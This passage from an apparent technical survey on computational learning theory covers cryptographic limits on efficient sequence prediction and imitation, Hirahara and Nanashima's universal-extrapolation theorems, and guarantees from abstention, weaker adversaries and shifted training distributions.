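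The example does assume that one-way functions exist, which is equivalent to the existence of pseudorandom generators. Under this assumption, much weaker goals than sequence prediction are also out of reach. Goldberg and colleagues list five learning tasks in an order where an efficient algorithm for each would give one for the next:

- predicting any sequence from a fast source
- approximating an unknown distribution from samples
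- agnostic learning
- realizable learning with queries
- labelling inputs slightly better than chance, on average over functions that an efficient process chose

Even an algorithm for the last task would break pseudorandom functions. Goldberg and colleagues add that the success of practical machine learning doesn't contradict this, because the tasks require a guarantee for all functions that small circuits can compute, and practical methods have no such guarantee.

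### Learnable from random examples but not in every order

Avrim Blum proved in 1994 that if one-way functions exist, some classes are efficiently learnable from random examples but not from a sequence that an adversary chooses. An efficient learner succeeds on such a sequence if its total number of mistakes is polynomial.

A tree of pseudorandom keys gives a class of this kind. A generator turns a secret seed into a left key and a right key, turns each of those into two more keys, and so on for 100 levels. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ keys at the bottom determines one label. Input number i consists of i and the right-hand keys that branch off the path from the top of the tree to bottom key i. With two levels instead of 100, the inputs are:

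| Input | Keys it contains | Labels that anyone can compute from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom key 2, and the key above 3 and 4 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | The key above 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | Bottom key 4 | 4 |
| 4 | None | None |

An efficient learner can use each input on the list to compute all later inputs and their labels, but not to predict that input's own label or any earlier one. Every input not on the list has label 0.

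With random examples, the learner keeps the lowest-numbered input it has seen with label 1. From that input, it can compute every later input on the list and its label, and it predicts 0 for every earlier input. It is wrong only if a new example has label 1 and a lower number than every training example with label 1. After 999 examples, the probability of this is at most 1 in 1,000 for any distribution.

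The adversary presents the list backwards. Each new input then reveals only labels the learner has already seen, so an efficient learner gets about half of the new labels wrong. The list is far too long for the learner to reach its end. A mixture over all 128-bit seeds still loses at most 128 bits in total, in any order.

The adversary again changes only the order of the inputs. A guarantee for random examples therefore doesn't ensure that an efficient learner can match the mixture's guarantee on every sequence, even for a class that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense.

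### Sampling a program that fits the past

Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin wrote in 1990 that universal extrapolation, the task of efficiently predicting any sequence that an efficient process generated, is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. They gave neither an exact statement nor a proof. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) supplied both. Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a world without one-way functions where some problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check, are still hard on typical inputs.

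The theorem concerns a time-limited version of Solomonoff's mixture. Qᵗ(x) is the probability that a universal computer outputs x when it runs for t steps with t random bits as its program. The random bits begin with a given d-bit program with probability about 2^(−d), and the remaining bits can serve as that program's coin tosses. Qᵗ is therefore a mixture over all randomized programs that finish within t steps, with more weight on shorter ones.

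To predict from this mixture, we need a random program whose output begins with the past, so that we can read off what it outputs next. Finding one by trial and error is infeasible, because if the past is 1,000 patternless bits, it takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials.

However, the map from a program to the beginning of its output is easy to compute. If no function is one-way, an efficient algorithm can invert this map on typical outputs. The algorithm must choose nearly at random among all the programs that fit the past. If it could return any program that fits, it might always return one that prints the past literally and then adds zeros, which would be useless for prediction. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that without one-way functions, efficient algorithms can also invert functions in this stronger sense.

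"Typical" here means typical of outputs of Qᵗ, but the actual sequence comes from an unknown source. By dominance, if the source has a d-bit program, any set of sequences is at most about 2^d times as likely under the source as under Qᵗ. An algorithm that fails on one in a billion outputs of Qᵗ therefore fails on at most about one in a million outputs of a source with a ten-bit program.

The other half of the equivalence follows from the example with the seed. An efficient universal extrapolator would predict the generator's output, so pseudorandom generators couldn't exist, and neither could one-way functions.

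### What "almost always" means

By the usual mixture bound, the extra loss of Qᵗ compared with a source that has a d-bit program is on the order of d bits in expectation. Over a long enough sequence, most positions therefore have very little extra loss. Hirahara and Nanashima show that, ignoring constants, d/(δε²) positions are enough for the predicted probabilities to be within ε of the true ones at all but a fraction δ of positions. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, with ε = 10% and δ = 5%, this is two million positions.

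The efficient algorithm may fail at a few positions, for unlikely outcomes of the source's coin tosses, or for a few values of any secret that the source uses. The theorem doesn't exclude such values, but it shows that they are rare if an efficient process chose the secret.

Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum studied a special case in 2006. Alice and Bob share a secret and exchange messages. Eve overhears the messages and tries to produce a next message that Alice can't distinguish from Bob's. Eve doesn't know the secret, but she knows the programs that Alice and Bob run, and she chooses when to impersonate Bob. Naor and Rothblum proved that an efficient Eve can learn to do this if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

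Universal extrapolation works without knowing the programs, and for most moments rather than one chosen moment. It also reduces the number of messages needed for an s-bit secret from s/(ε⁴δ²) to s/(ε²δ), ignoring constants. With a 128-bit secret and the same ε and δ as before, the number falls from 512 million to 256,000.

Hirahara and Nanashima extend the method to sources that respond to inputs, as a demonstrator does, but the same process must generate both the inputs and the responses within the time limit. This excludes an adversary who runs the predictor to choose the inputs, because the predictor itself takes longer than the limit. Raising the limit also makes the predictor slower, so the adversary would still exceed it.

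Matching a source's probabilities is different from guessing its next response correctly. If a source outputs 1 with probability 2/3, a predictor that independently outputs 1 at the same rate agrees with it only 5/9 of the time, while one that always answers 1 is right 2/3 of the time. To guess well, the predictor can sample many responses and take the majority.

### How the cost grows with computational depth

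Whether a past is easy or hard for the algorithm depends on its computational depth. For a string x and time limit t,

depth = log₂(1/Qᵗ(x)) − K(x)

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, however long that program runs. Depth measures how many extra bits the time limit adds to the description of x. If the depth is 30, only about one in a billion random programs that output x manage it within t steps.

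A string of 1,000 random bits is shallow, because its shortest description is about 1,000 bits with or without a time limit. The output of a fast pseudorandom generator is shallow too, because a short program produces it quickly.

A table that records which of the first million programs eventually halt can be very deep. We can describe it using only the number of programs that halt, which takes about 20 bits, and a fixed procedure that runs all the programs until that many have stopped. The remaining programs must then run forever. But the procedure can take longer than any practical time limit, and a faster program may have to contain much of the table.

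Hirahara and Nanashima prove that if one-way functions don't exist, a single algorithm approximates the predictions of Qᵗ for every past, even in the worst case. Its running time is polynomial in t, 1/ε and 2^depth, and every ten extra bits of depth multiply 2^depth by about 1,000. For the deepest pasts, the algorithm is no better than trying every possibility.

Efficient processes rarely produce deep strings. The probability that a fast process outputs a string of depth above k is at most a constant times t/2^k. If t is a million and k is 60, this bound is about one in a trillion, times the constant. So if one-way functions did not exist, hard pasts would still exist, but an efficient adversary would almost never find one.

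### A guarantee for every source

This algorithm can still fail on a source with an unlucky secret. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, remove this exception under the stronger assumption that an efficient randomized algorithm can estimate how compressible any string is. For every string x and time limit t, its estimate must be at least K(x) and at most slightly more than the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps.

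Such an algorithm would break every pseudorandom generator. Its estimate would almost always be close to a million for a million random bits, but not much above 128 for a million bits generated from a 128-bit seed. The assumption therefore implies that one-way functions don't exist.

The two assumptions are closely related. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions don't exist if and only if an efficient algorithm can compute time-limited compressibility for most random strings. That algorithm may give wrong answers on the remaining strings without warning. The 2025 assumption, which is stronger, is equivalent to having an algorithm that reports failure on those strings instead. It is an open question whether the first kind of algorithm can be turned into the second. The 2025 assumption would follow if typical instances of all NP problems were easy in this error-free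 sense, but Goldberg and colleagues say nobody knows whether the converse is true.

Under the stronger assumption, one efficient algorithm works for every source that runs within t steps, whatever secret its program contains. The required number of positions depends on the program length s and the number of bits n in each symbol. This table omits constants and logarithms, and its third column assumes s = 128, n = 1, ε = 10% and δ = 5%.

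| Predictor | Positions needed | Example | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the sequence length in advance | s/(ε²δ) | 256,000 | t^(c/δ) for a constant c |
| Doesn't know the length | s·n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) | 4 × 10¹⁴ | Polynomial in t |
| Lower bound, even with unlimited time | s/ε² + s/δ | 15,360 | – |

A deterministic source produces a single fixed sequence, so the theorem applies to every sequence that is long enough and has a short, fast program, though the predictor may still be wrong at a few positions. This is consistent with the argument that every predictor has a sequence that defeats it. The predictor takes more than t steps, so a program that runs it to build such a sequence exceeds the time limit.

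### Splitting the past into advice and context

The 2025 predictor uses a different mixture from Qᵗ. It divides the sequence into blocks and lets the random programs read all earlier blocks as "advice". A program's output then only has to match the "context", which is the part of the current block that the predictor has already received.

Suppose a sequence of 100 blocks has a total depth of 1,000 bits. The earlier method may need on the order of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to predict it. Under their assumption, Hirahara and Nanashima prove a chain rule for depth. The depths of the blocks, each measured with the earlier blocks as advice, add up to at most the depth of the whole sequence plus an overhead of order log t per block. The average depth per block is therefore at most ten bits plus the overhead, and 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

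The overhead also prevents the predictor from making every symbol its own block. It can be up to about log t bits per block, which would be more than the size of a one-bit symbol. In a block of 40,000 symbols, an overhead of 20 bits adds only 0.0005 bits per symbol.

Some blocks may still be too deep. The version with fully polynomial running time merges neighbouring blocks that are shallow enough, which roughly halves the number of blocks, and repeats the process with the new division. After about log₂(1/δ) rounds, or five if δ = 5%, all but a fraction δ of the original blocks have been shallow in some round. The round that suits the next block isn't known in advance, so the predictor uses an equal mixture of the predictions from all the rounds.

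### What holds without any assumption

Hirahara and Nanashima also prove a theorem that doesn't depend on whether one-way functions exist. It concerns sources for which some efficient predictor gets within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction ε of the bits, for every constant ε. They show that these are exactly the sources whose output is compressible block by block:

expected total of log₂(1/Q(block | earlier blocks)) ≤ entropy + ε × number of bits

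Q is the time-limited mixture with the earlier blocks as advice. The entropy is the lowest expected loss any predictor could have, even one given the source.

Compressing the pseudorandom generator's output block by block can take far more bits than compressing it all at once. The million output bits have an entropy of at most 128 bits, and a short, fast program that contains the seed describes them all. But no fast program can recover the seed from the earlier blocks, and if the blocks are short, a program that contains the seed is longer than the block it describes. Nearly every block then takes its full length to describe, for a total of about a million bits.

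The same theorem provides an explicit predictor that succeeds whenever any efficient predictor does, once its time limit is a large enough polynomial and the sequence is long enough. With blocks of 20 bits, for example, it tries random programs, each able to read all the earlier blocks, until one produces output that begins with the bits seen so far in the current block. About a million trials, times a constant, are enough, because a program has to match only those bits, not the whole past, and some short program prints them.

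The constant comes from the universal computer, and Hirahara and Nanashima say it may make the predictor too slow in practice. Greater accuracy also takes more computation, because halving ε requires doubling the block length, which squares the number of trials. Whether a similar equivalence holds with a running time polynomial in 1/ε is still open.

Hirahara and Nanashima connect the theorem to a 2018 finding by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier that neural networks compress their training data well when they predict each part from the parts before it. Hirahara and Nanashima see large language models as the opposite of their own predictor, since these models work well in practice but may not be optimal in theory. Goldberg and colleagues caution that the theory doesn't yet yield guarantees for actual language models.

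### The remaining distance from the mixture's bound

These theorems concern different mixtures, and none of them gives an efficient predictor the exact mixture's bound on total loss.

| Result | Mixture | Assumption | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes mixture | Any list of hypotheses with prior weights | Unlimited computation | Every sequence |
| Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023 | Programs that run for t steps, conditioned on the whole past | No one-way functions | Every past, at a cost exponential in its depth |
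| Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025 | The same kind of programs with earlier blocks as advice, conditioned on the current block | An efficient estimate of compressibility | Most positions, for every fast source |
| The same paper, without assumptions | The same mixture with short blocks | None | Most positions, for sources that some efficient predictor can handle |

For a 128-bit source, with blocks of 40,000 symbols and an overhead of 20 bits per block, the 2025 bound on extra loss is about 128 + 500 bits over a million symbols, ignoring constants. Over a billion symbols it is about 500,000 bits, while the bound for Qᵗ itself stays at about 128 bits. Longer blocks slow this growth but don't stop it.

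Being close to the true probabilities doesn't limit logarithmic loss either. If a predictor gives probability zero to something that happens one time in a thousand, its probabilities are off by only 0.1%, but its expected loss is infinite. Goldberg and colleagues show how to repair this by giving half of the weight to uniformly random strings. If the original predictions for an n-bit string are within ε of the truth, the repaired predictor's expected loss exceeds the optimum by at most εn bits plus a constant. For n = 1,000 and ε = 1%, this bound is ten bits plus the constant, and for a fixed ε it grows with n.

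Unlike the exact mixture's bound, the guarantees for efficient predictors also require that a fast program generated the sequence. Hirahara and Nanashima list finding a framework that combines agnostic learning with sequence prediction as an important open problem.

Goldberg and colleagues ask for the weakest assumption under which an efficient algorithm could continue every past, including the deepest ones, as the time-limited mixture would.

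## Guarantees that efficient learners can still give

If one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor matches a mixture over all fast programs. Efficient learners can still give useful guarantees if we consider fewer hypotheses, let the learner decline to answer, assume a weaker adversary, choose the training inputs, or set a lower standard for imitation.

### Lists short enough to run

With N equally weighted hypotheses, the exact mixture takes N evaluations per prediction, and its regret is still at most log₂ N bits on every sequence. For N = 1,000,000, this bound is the 20 bits computed earlier. A million predictions then take 10¹² evaluations, or about 17 minutes at a billion per second.

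This guarantee needs no cryptographic assumption. But doubling the list length N doubles the running time, even though it adds only one bit of regret, so prediction soon becomes too slow for longer lists. If the list contained all 2¹²⁸ keys of a cipher, each prediction would take about 3 × 10³⁸ evaluations.

Some larger mixtures can also be computed efficiently. Laplace's rule is the exact mixture over every possible bias of a coin, with all biases equally likely at the start, but it only has to count 1s and 0s. If C is the number of T-bit sequences with k 1s, the rule assigns each one probability 1/((T + 1)·C). Any single bias makes all C sequences equally likely, so it assigns each at most 1/C. The regret is therefore at most log₂(T + 1), or about 20 bits for a million coin tosses.

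For a list without such a formula, an optimization routine can reduce the computation. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, studied a game in which the learner follows one of N hypotheses in each round and incurs its loss, a number between 0 and 1. The standard method keeps a weight for every hypothesis and takes about N/ε² steps in total to bring the average regret per round below ε. Hazan and Koren add a routine that finds, in a single step, the hypothesis with the lowest loss on any weighted set of past rounds. With this routine, their algorithm needs about √N/ε² steps, which still grows with N. For N = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, the total falls from 100 million steps to 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

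The algorithm draws about √N hypotheses at random and tracks which of all N hypotheses is currently the best. The random sample probably includes one of the last √N hypotheses to lose the lead for good. Until this hypothesis leads for the last time, the learner can compete with it by weighing only the sample. After that, at most √N different hypotheses take the lead, and a second method needs to weigh only those.

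Hazan and Koren also prove that no algorithm can use fewer than about √N steps in general, which is still about 2 × 10¹⁹ steps for 2¹²⁸ hypotheses. When examples come at random, by contrast, one call to the routine on a number of examples proportional to log N is enough. An adversary can make the best hypothesis so far predict the next round poorly, as in the earlier example where a predictor that followed the most likely of 1,000 hypotheses could be wrong 999 times.

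The lower bound concerns losses between 0 and 1, so it doesn't directly limit logarithmic loss. It also assumes that the learner knows nothing about the hypotheses beyond their losses and the routine's answers. When the losses have helpful structure, such as linearity, the running time can often be polynomial in log N.

### Declining to answer

A learner that may decline to answer can handle test inputs that are nothing like its training data. In *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), a true function from a class of VC dimension v gives the correct label of every input. The learner first chooses a classifier h that fits m labelled examples. Then m fresh test inputs arrive from the same distribution, and an adversary who knows h replaces any number of them with inputs of its choice. The learner sees the resulting test inputs without labels and decides which ones to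 answer.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner answers at most a fraction e of the test inputs wrongly, and the inputs it refuses include at most a fraction e of the original test inputs, where

e = √((2v/m) · log₂(2m)) + (1/m) · log₂(1/δ)

For v = 10 and a million examples, e is about 2%. The learner may refuse nearly all of the adversary's own inputs. No general bound on those refusals is possible, because the adversary can choose inputs that the training data provide no information about.

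Seeing the test inputs is essential. Suppose the true label is "yes" only inside some interval of the line, but a million training examples are all labelled "no". The interval must then lie in one of the gaps between neighbouring training inputs, and the learner can't tell which. If it answers "no" everywhere, the adversary can put every test input inside the interval. If it refuses to answer in every gap, it refuses almost every fresh input.

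Once the learner sees the million test inputs, it can refuse only in gaps that contain more than 1,000 of them and answer "no" elsewhere. It then makes at most 1,000 errors, or 0.1%. However the adversary places the test inputs, fewer than 1,000 of the million gaps can contain more than 1,000 each, and even the fullest 1,000 gaps typically held only about 1% of the original test inputs.

The general algorithm, Rejectron, searches for a classifier in the class that agrees with h on all training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction e of the test inputs, counting only those not yet refused. If it finds one, it refuses every input where the two disagree and searches again. Each round refuses more than a fraction e of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/e rounds. When it finds none, h is wrong on at most a fraction e of the test inputs, again counting only those not refused,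 because otherwise the true function would be such a classifier. Rejectron also never refuses a training input, so by a VC argument it refuses few fresh inputs from the training distribution.

Each search takes one run of ordinary empirical risk minimization on an artificial data set. This set contains m + 1 copies of each training example with h's label, and one copy of each remaining test input with the opposite of h's label. For e = 2%, Rejectron needs about 50 such runs and no perturbation sets. But the minimization has to be efficient, which rules out the encoded tasks of Degwekar and colleagues, where fitting a classifier from the right class would require finding the key.

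Rejectron also needs more data than ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, any learner needs about v/e² labelled examples and as many unlabelled test inputs, while ordinary learning needs about v/e labelled examples. Noise further weakens the guarantee. If the best classifier is wrong on 1% of both the training and the test data, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of √0.01, or 10%.

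In a small experiment with handwritten letters, the adversary found letters that the classifier got wrong and repeated them many times in the test set. A rule for refusing to classify inputs fails if it is chosen without looking at the test inputs and accepts even one of those letters, because the adversary can repeat that letter. A variant of Rejectron kept high accuracy and refused mostly the repeated letters. In a second test, after training on lower-case letters only, it refused mostly capitals.

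### A stream with injected inputs

Many learners have to answer before they see the other test inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel et al., 2023) models this case. In a stream of T inputs, some are clean draws from a fixed distribution, and an adversary injects the rest. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the true label, but never finds out which inputs were clean. It is penalized for every wrong answer and for abstaining on clean inputs, but not for abstaining on injected ones. If a demonstrator provides the labels, abstaining amounts to asking for help.

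Suppose the true function outputs "yes" for inputs above an unknown threshold between 0 and 1. If a learner must always answer, an adversary can force it to make any number of errors, even though v = 1, by repeatedly presenting inputs between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes", where either answer may be wrong.

Now suppose the learner can abstain and knows that clean inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. While the uncertain stretch is longer than one millionth, the learner gives the answer that fits the larger part of the remaining thresholds. Each error at least halves the stretch, so there are at most 20 errors. Once the stretch is one millionth or shorter, the learner abstains on any input that falls inside it. A clean input falls there with probability at most one in a million, so the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs over a million rounds is at most one.

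Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, extend this idea to every class with a finite VC dimension. In place of the length of a stretch, they measure uncertainty by

1 + β·ρ₁ + β²·ρ₂ + … + β^v·ρ_v

where ρ_k is the probability that the remaining classifiers can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way, and β is a number set in advance. For each new input, the learner computes what this sum would become under either label. It abstains if both values stay large and otherwise predicts the label with the larger value, so an error shrinks the sum by at least a quarter. The sum starts at (1 + β)^v or less and never falls below 1, which gives

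wrong answers ≤ v · log(1 + β)/log(4/3)

expected abstentions on clean inputs ≤ 2T/β

With v = 10 and β = T = 1,000,000, the learner gives at most about 480 wrong answers and, in expectation, abstains on at most two clean inputs. The earlier bound by Goel and colleagues grew with v² instead of v.

The learner does much worse if it doesn't know the clean distribution. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that the expected number of errors and charged abstentions can then be of order √T, even for a class with v = 1. In the proof, the inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each classifier outputs "yes" along one path from the root to a leaf.

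For T = 1,000,000, the adversary picks a random path and divides the stream into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. Each block shows random children of one node on the path, moving down a level each time. Each of these nodes has 1,000 children, only one of which is on the path. One block, chosen at random, consists of clean inputs, but the learner cannot tell which. An abstention therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling in the clean block. Until the child on the path appears, answering "no" has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Either choice adds an expected penalty on the order of 1/1,000 per round, or several hundred over the stream. A learner that knew the distribution would give at most 48 wrong answers and make an expected two penalized abstentions at most.

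*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first bounds for every class with a finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown. Both kinds of error grew as T^(3/4) if the adversary had to fix its inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues found the best possible trade-off for this case. This table omits constants, and the learner's designer can choose any α from 0 up to 1.

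| Clean distribution | Adversary | Wrong answers | Expected abstentions on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Reacts to the learner | v log T | 2 |
| Unknown | Fixes its inputs in advance | T^α | v·T^(1−α) |
| Unknown, linear classifiers in d dimensions | Reacts to the learner | T^α + d⁵ log⁵ T | d⁵·T^(1−α)·log⁵ T |

In the second row, the best balance between the two kinds of error gives about √(vT) of each, or roughly 3,200 for v = 10 and T = 1,000,000 rounds. This guarantee holds up to constants even if the learner sees no label after abstaining. The last row is informative only for extremely long streams. With d = 10 and the same T, d⁵ log⁵ T is about 50 billion, far more than the number of rounds.

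These results limit errors but not running time. Edelman and Goel point out that, for the original learner that knows the distribution, the number of samples needed to estimate the necessary probabilities would naively be T raised to a power proportional to v. Rejectron is therefore closer to practical, although it requires a whole batch of test inputs.

### Weaker adversaries

Cryptography can also protect a classifier by making attacks too hard to find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures to do this. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but no efficient algorithm can sign a new message without the private key.

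The construction starts from any task that has an accurate but fragile classifier h. Each input of the new task contains an original input x, a signature of x, and the public key encoded with an error-correcting code. Every example has its own key pair, so the learner needs no secret. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. It returns h(x) if the signature is valid and reports tampering otherwise.

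Suppose the encoded key survives any 1,000 changed bits, and a signature has 256 bits. An efficient adversary who can change up to 1,000 bits has no good option:

- Changing x invalidates the signature, and the adversary can't produce a new one.
- Changing only the signature leaves h(x) as it was.
- Substituting a key of its own would take more than 1,000 changes.

The adversary therefore succeeds only slightly more often than h errs on unaltered inputs. An adversary with unlimited time could try every signature until it found a valid one, and would then need at most 256 more changes than fooling h alone requires.

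Signing the inputs of Degwekar and colleagues' encoded task lets a rule that reads the label bit withstand every efficient adversary that makes up to 1,000 changes. Without signatures, a single flip defeats this rule. Even with them, every efficient learner fails against an adversary with unlimited time.

The definition counts the classifier as successful when it reports tampering instead of answering, so an adversary can still prevent an answer by flipping one bit of x. Garg and colleagues give a second task in which the classifier must always answer and each input carries many copies of the signature. Efficient adversaries almost never succeed on this task, but an adversary with unlimited computation reduces the classifier to guessing.

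Limiting an adversary's computation doesn't protect every classifier. Garg and colleagues cite a result by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that when an input's coordinates are independent, an efficient attack can find an error by changing only a small share of them. Garg and colleagues also prove that a gap between efficient and unlimited adversaries can exist only if some problems in NP are hard on typical inputs. Whether such a gap exists for image classification is an open question.

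In smoothed online learning, the adversary has unlimited computing power but can't choose exact inputs. It chooses a distribution for each input, which may give no region more than K times the probability that a fixed base distribution gives it. In the threshold task with a uniform base distribution and K = 100, the shortest interval to which the adversary can confine an input has length 0.01.

A learner that always gives the answer that fits most of the remaining thresholds halves the interval that could contain the true threshold with each error. After 27 errors, this interval is shorter than one hundred-millionth, so each later input falls inside it with probability below one in a million. Over a million rounds, the expected number of errors is therefore below 28, and the learner never abstains.

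Smoothing stops attacks that depend on exact placement, such as presenting Blum's list of inputs backwards. If the base distribution covers the list evenly, the adversary has to spread each choice over at least a 1/K fraction of the list. But smoothing doesn't make a pseudorandom function learnable, because its values are unpredictable even at random inputs.

### Training on other inputs

Different training inputs can also make a hard task feasible, as queries near the training points did for conjunctions. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proves that if one-way functions exist, efficient learners sometimes do better when they train on a different distribution from the one they are tested on.

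The proof modifies a pseudorandom function with, for example, a 128-bit key and 128-bit inputs. It replaces the label at each of 128 special inputs with one bit of the key and leaves all other labels unchanged. The test inputs are drawn uniformly from all 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

If the training inputs come from the same uniform distribution, each has only about a 4 in 10³⁷ chance of being special. An efficient learner then gets only pseudorandom labels and does no better than a coin toss on fresh inputs. If the training inputs instead come only from the 128 special ones, about 1,200 random examples will include all of them with 99% probability. The learner then has the key and can compute every label.

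The difference is only in computing time, since a learner that could test every key could learn from ordinary examples. The method also depends on inputs whose labels reveal the key, and the unmodified pseudorandom function has no such inputs. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that some examples in the construction are much more informative than others and leaves open whether the same is true of more natural tasks.

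### Imitation that no efficient observer can detect

Sometimes an imitator only needs to produce behaviour that no efficient observer can distinguish from the demonstrator's. This is a weaker goal than predicting the demonstrator's exact responses.

Suppose a demonstrator answers every input with one bit of a pseudorandom function. An efficient imitator can't predict the answer to a new input better than chance, but it can toss a coin, record the result and repeat it if the same input comes back. The imitator then behaves like a random function. By the definition of pseudorandomness, an efficient observer without the key can't tell the imitator from the demonstrator, even though the two give different answers to new inputs half of the time.

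An observer who has the key can compute the right answers, so the imitator passes a check of 20 new inputs only about once in a million attempts. An observer who has recorded the demonstrator's answers to those inputs can make the same check without the key. The weaker goal is therefore enough only if nobody who relies on the answers can check them. For example, random bits are useless as the code to a lock.

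Efficient learners can't achieve even this goal for some demonstrators. Consider a demonstrator that signs every message it receives. An efficient imitator can't produce a valid signature for a new message, and anyone can use the public key to detect the failure.

Xiao (2010), in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, compares generating with predicting under a stricter standard. The learner receives samples from an unknown efficient generator, such as pieces of music in one composer's style, and must build a generator with nearly the same distribution, so that even an observer with unlimited computing power could barely tell the two apart. Xiao proves that if an efficient learner could do this for every generator that is a small circuit, then an efficient learner could also predict the labels that any small circuit gives, as long as an efficient process produces the inputs.

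To see why, suppose the samples are pairs (x, F(x)) for a pseudorandom function F. The learned generator would produce new pairs that are almost always correct. No generator could do this for a truly random function, so anyone who could query the function could tell the two cases apart by checking the new pairs. Pseudorandom functions would then not exist, and efficient algorithms could invert small circuits, as in universal extrapolation. A learner could therefore predict labels by learning to generate labelled examples and then running the generator backwards from a given input to find its label.

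The coin-tossing imitator isn't a counterexample, because half of its pairs are wrong and an observer with unlimited time could find the key and detect the errors. Xiao's theorem also concerns the class of all small circuits, and for particular classes, generating can be easy while predicting is hard.

One of Xiao's examples uses a number N that is the product of two secret primes, each leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Half of the training examples reveal a digit of N, and the others give a number x and whether it is a square modulo N. The learner soon knows N and can then generate correctly labelled examples by choosing the label first. With N = 21, for instance, 5² = 25 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 21, so 4 is a square, while its negative, 21 − 4 = 17, is not. An efficient test identifies some other non-squares, but it can't distinguish squares like 4 from non-squares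 like 17.

Cryptographers assume that, for a large N, no efficient algorithm can tell them apart without knowing the prime factors of N. The learner can therefore reproduce the distribution of examples almost perfectly if it picks the numbers itself, but it can often do no better than guess when someone else picks the number.
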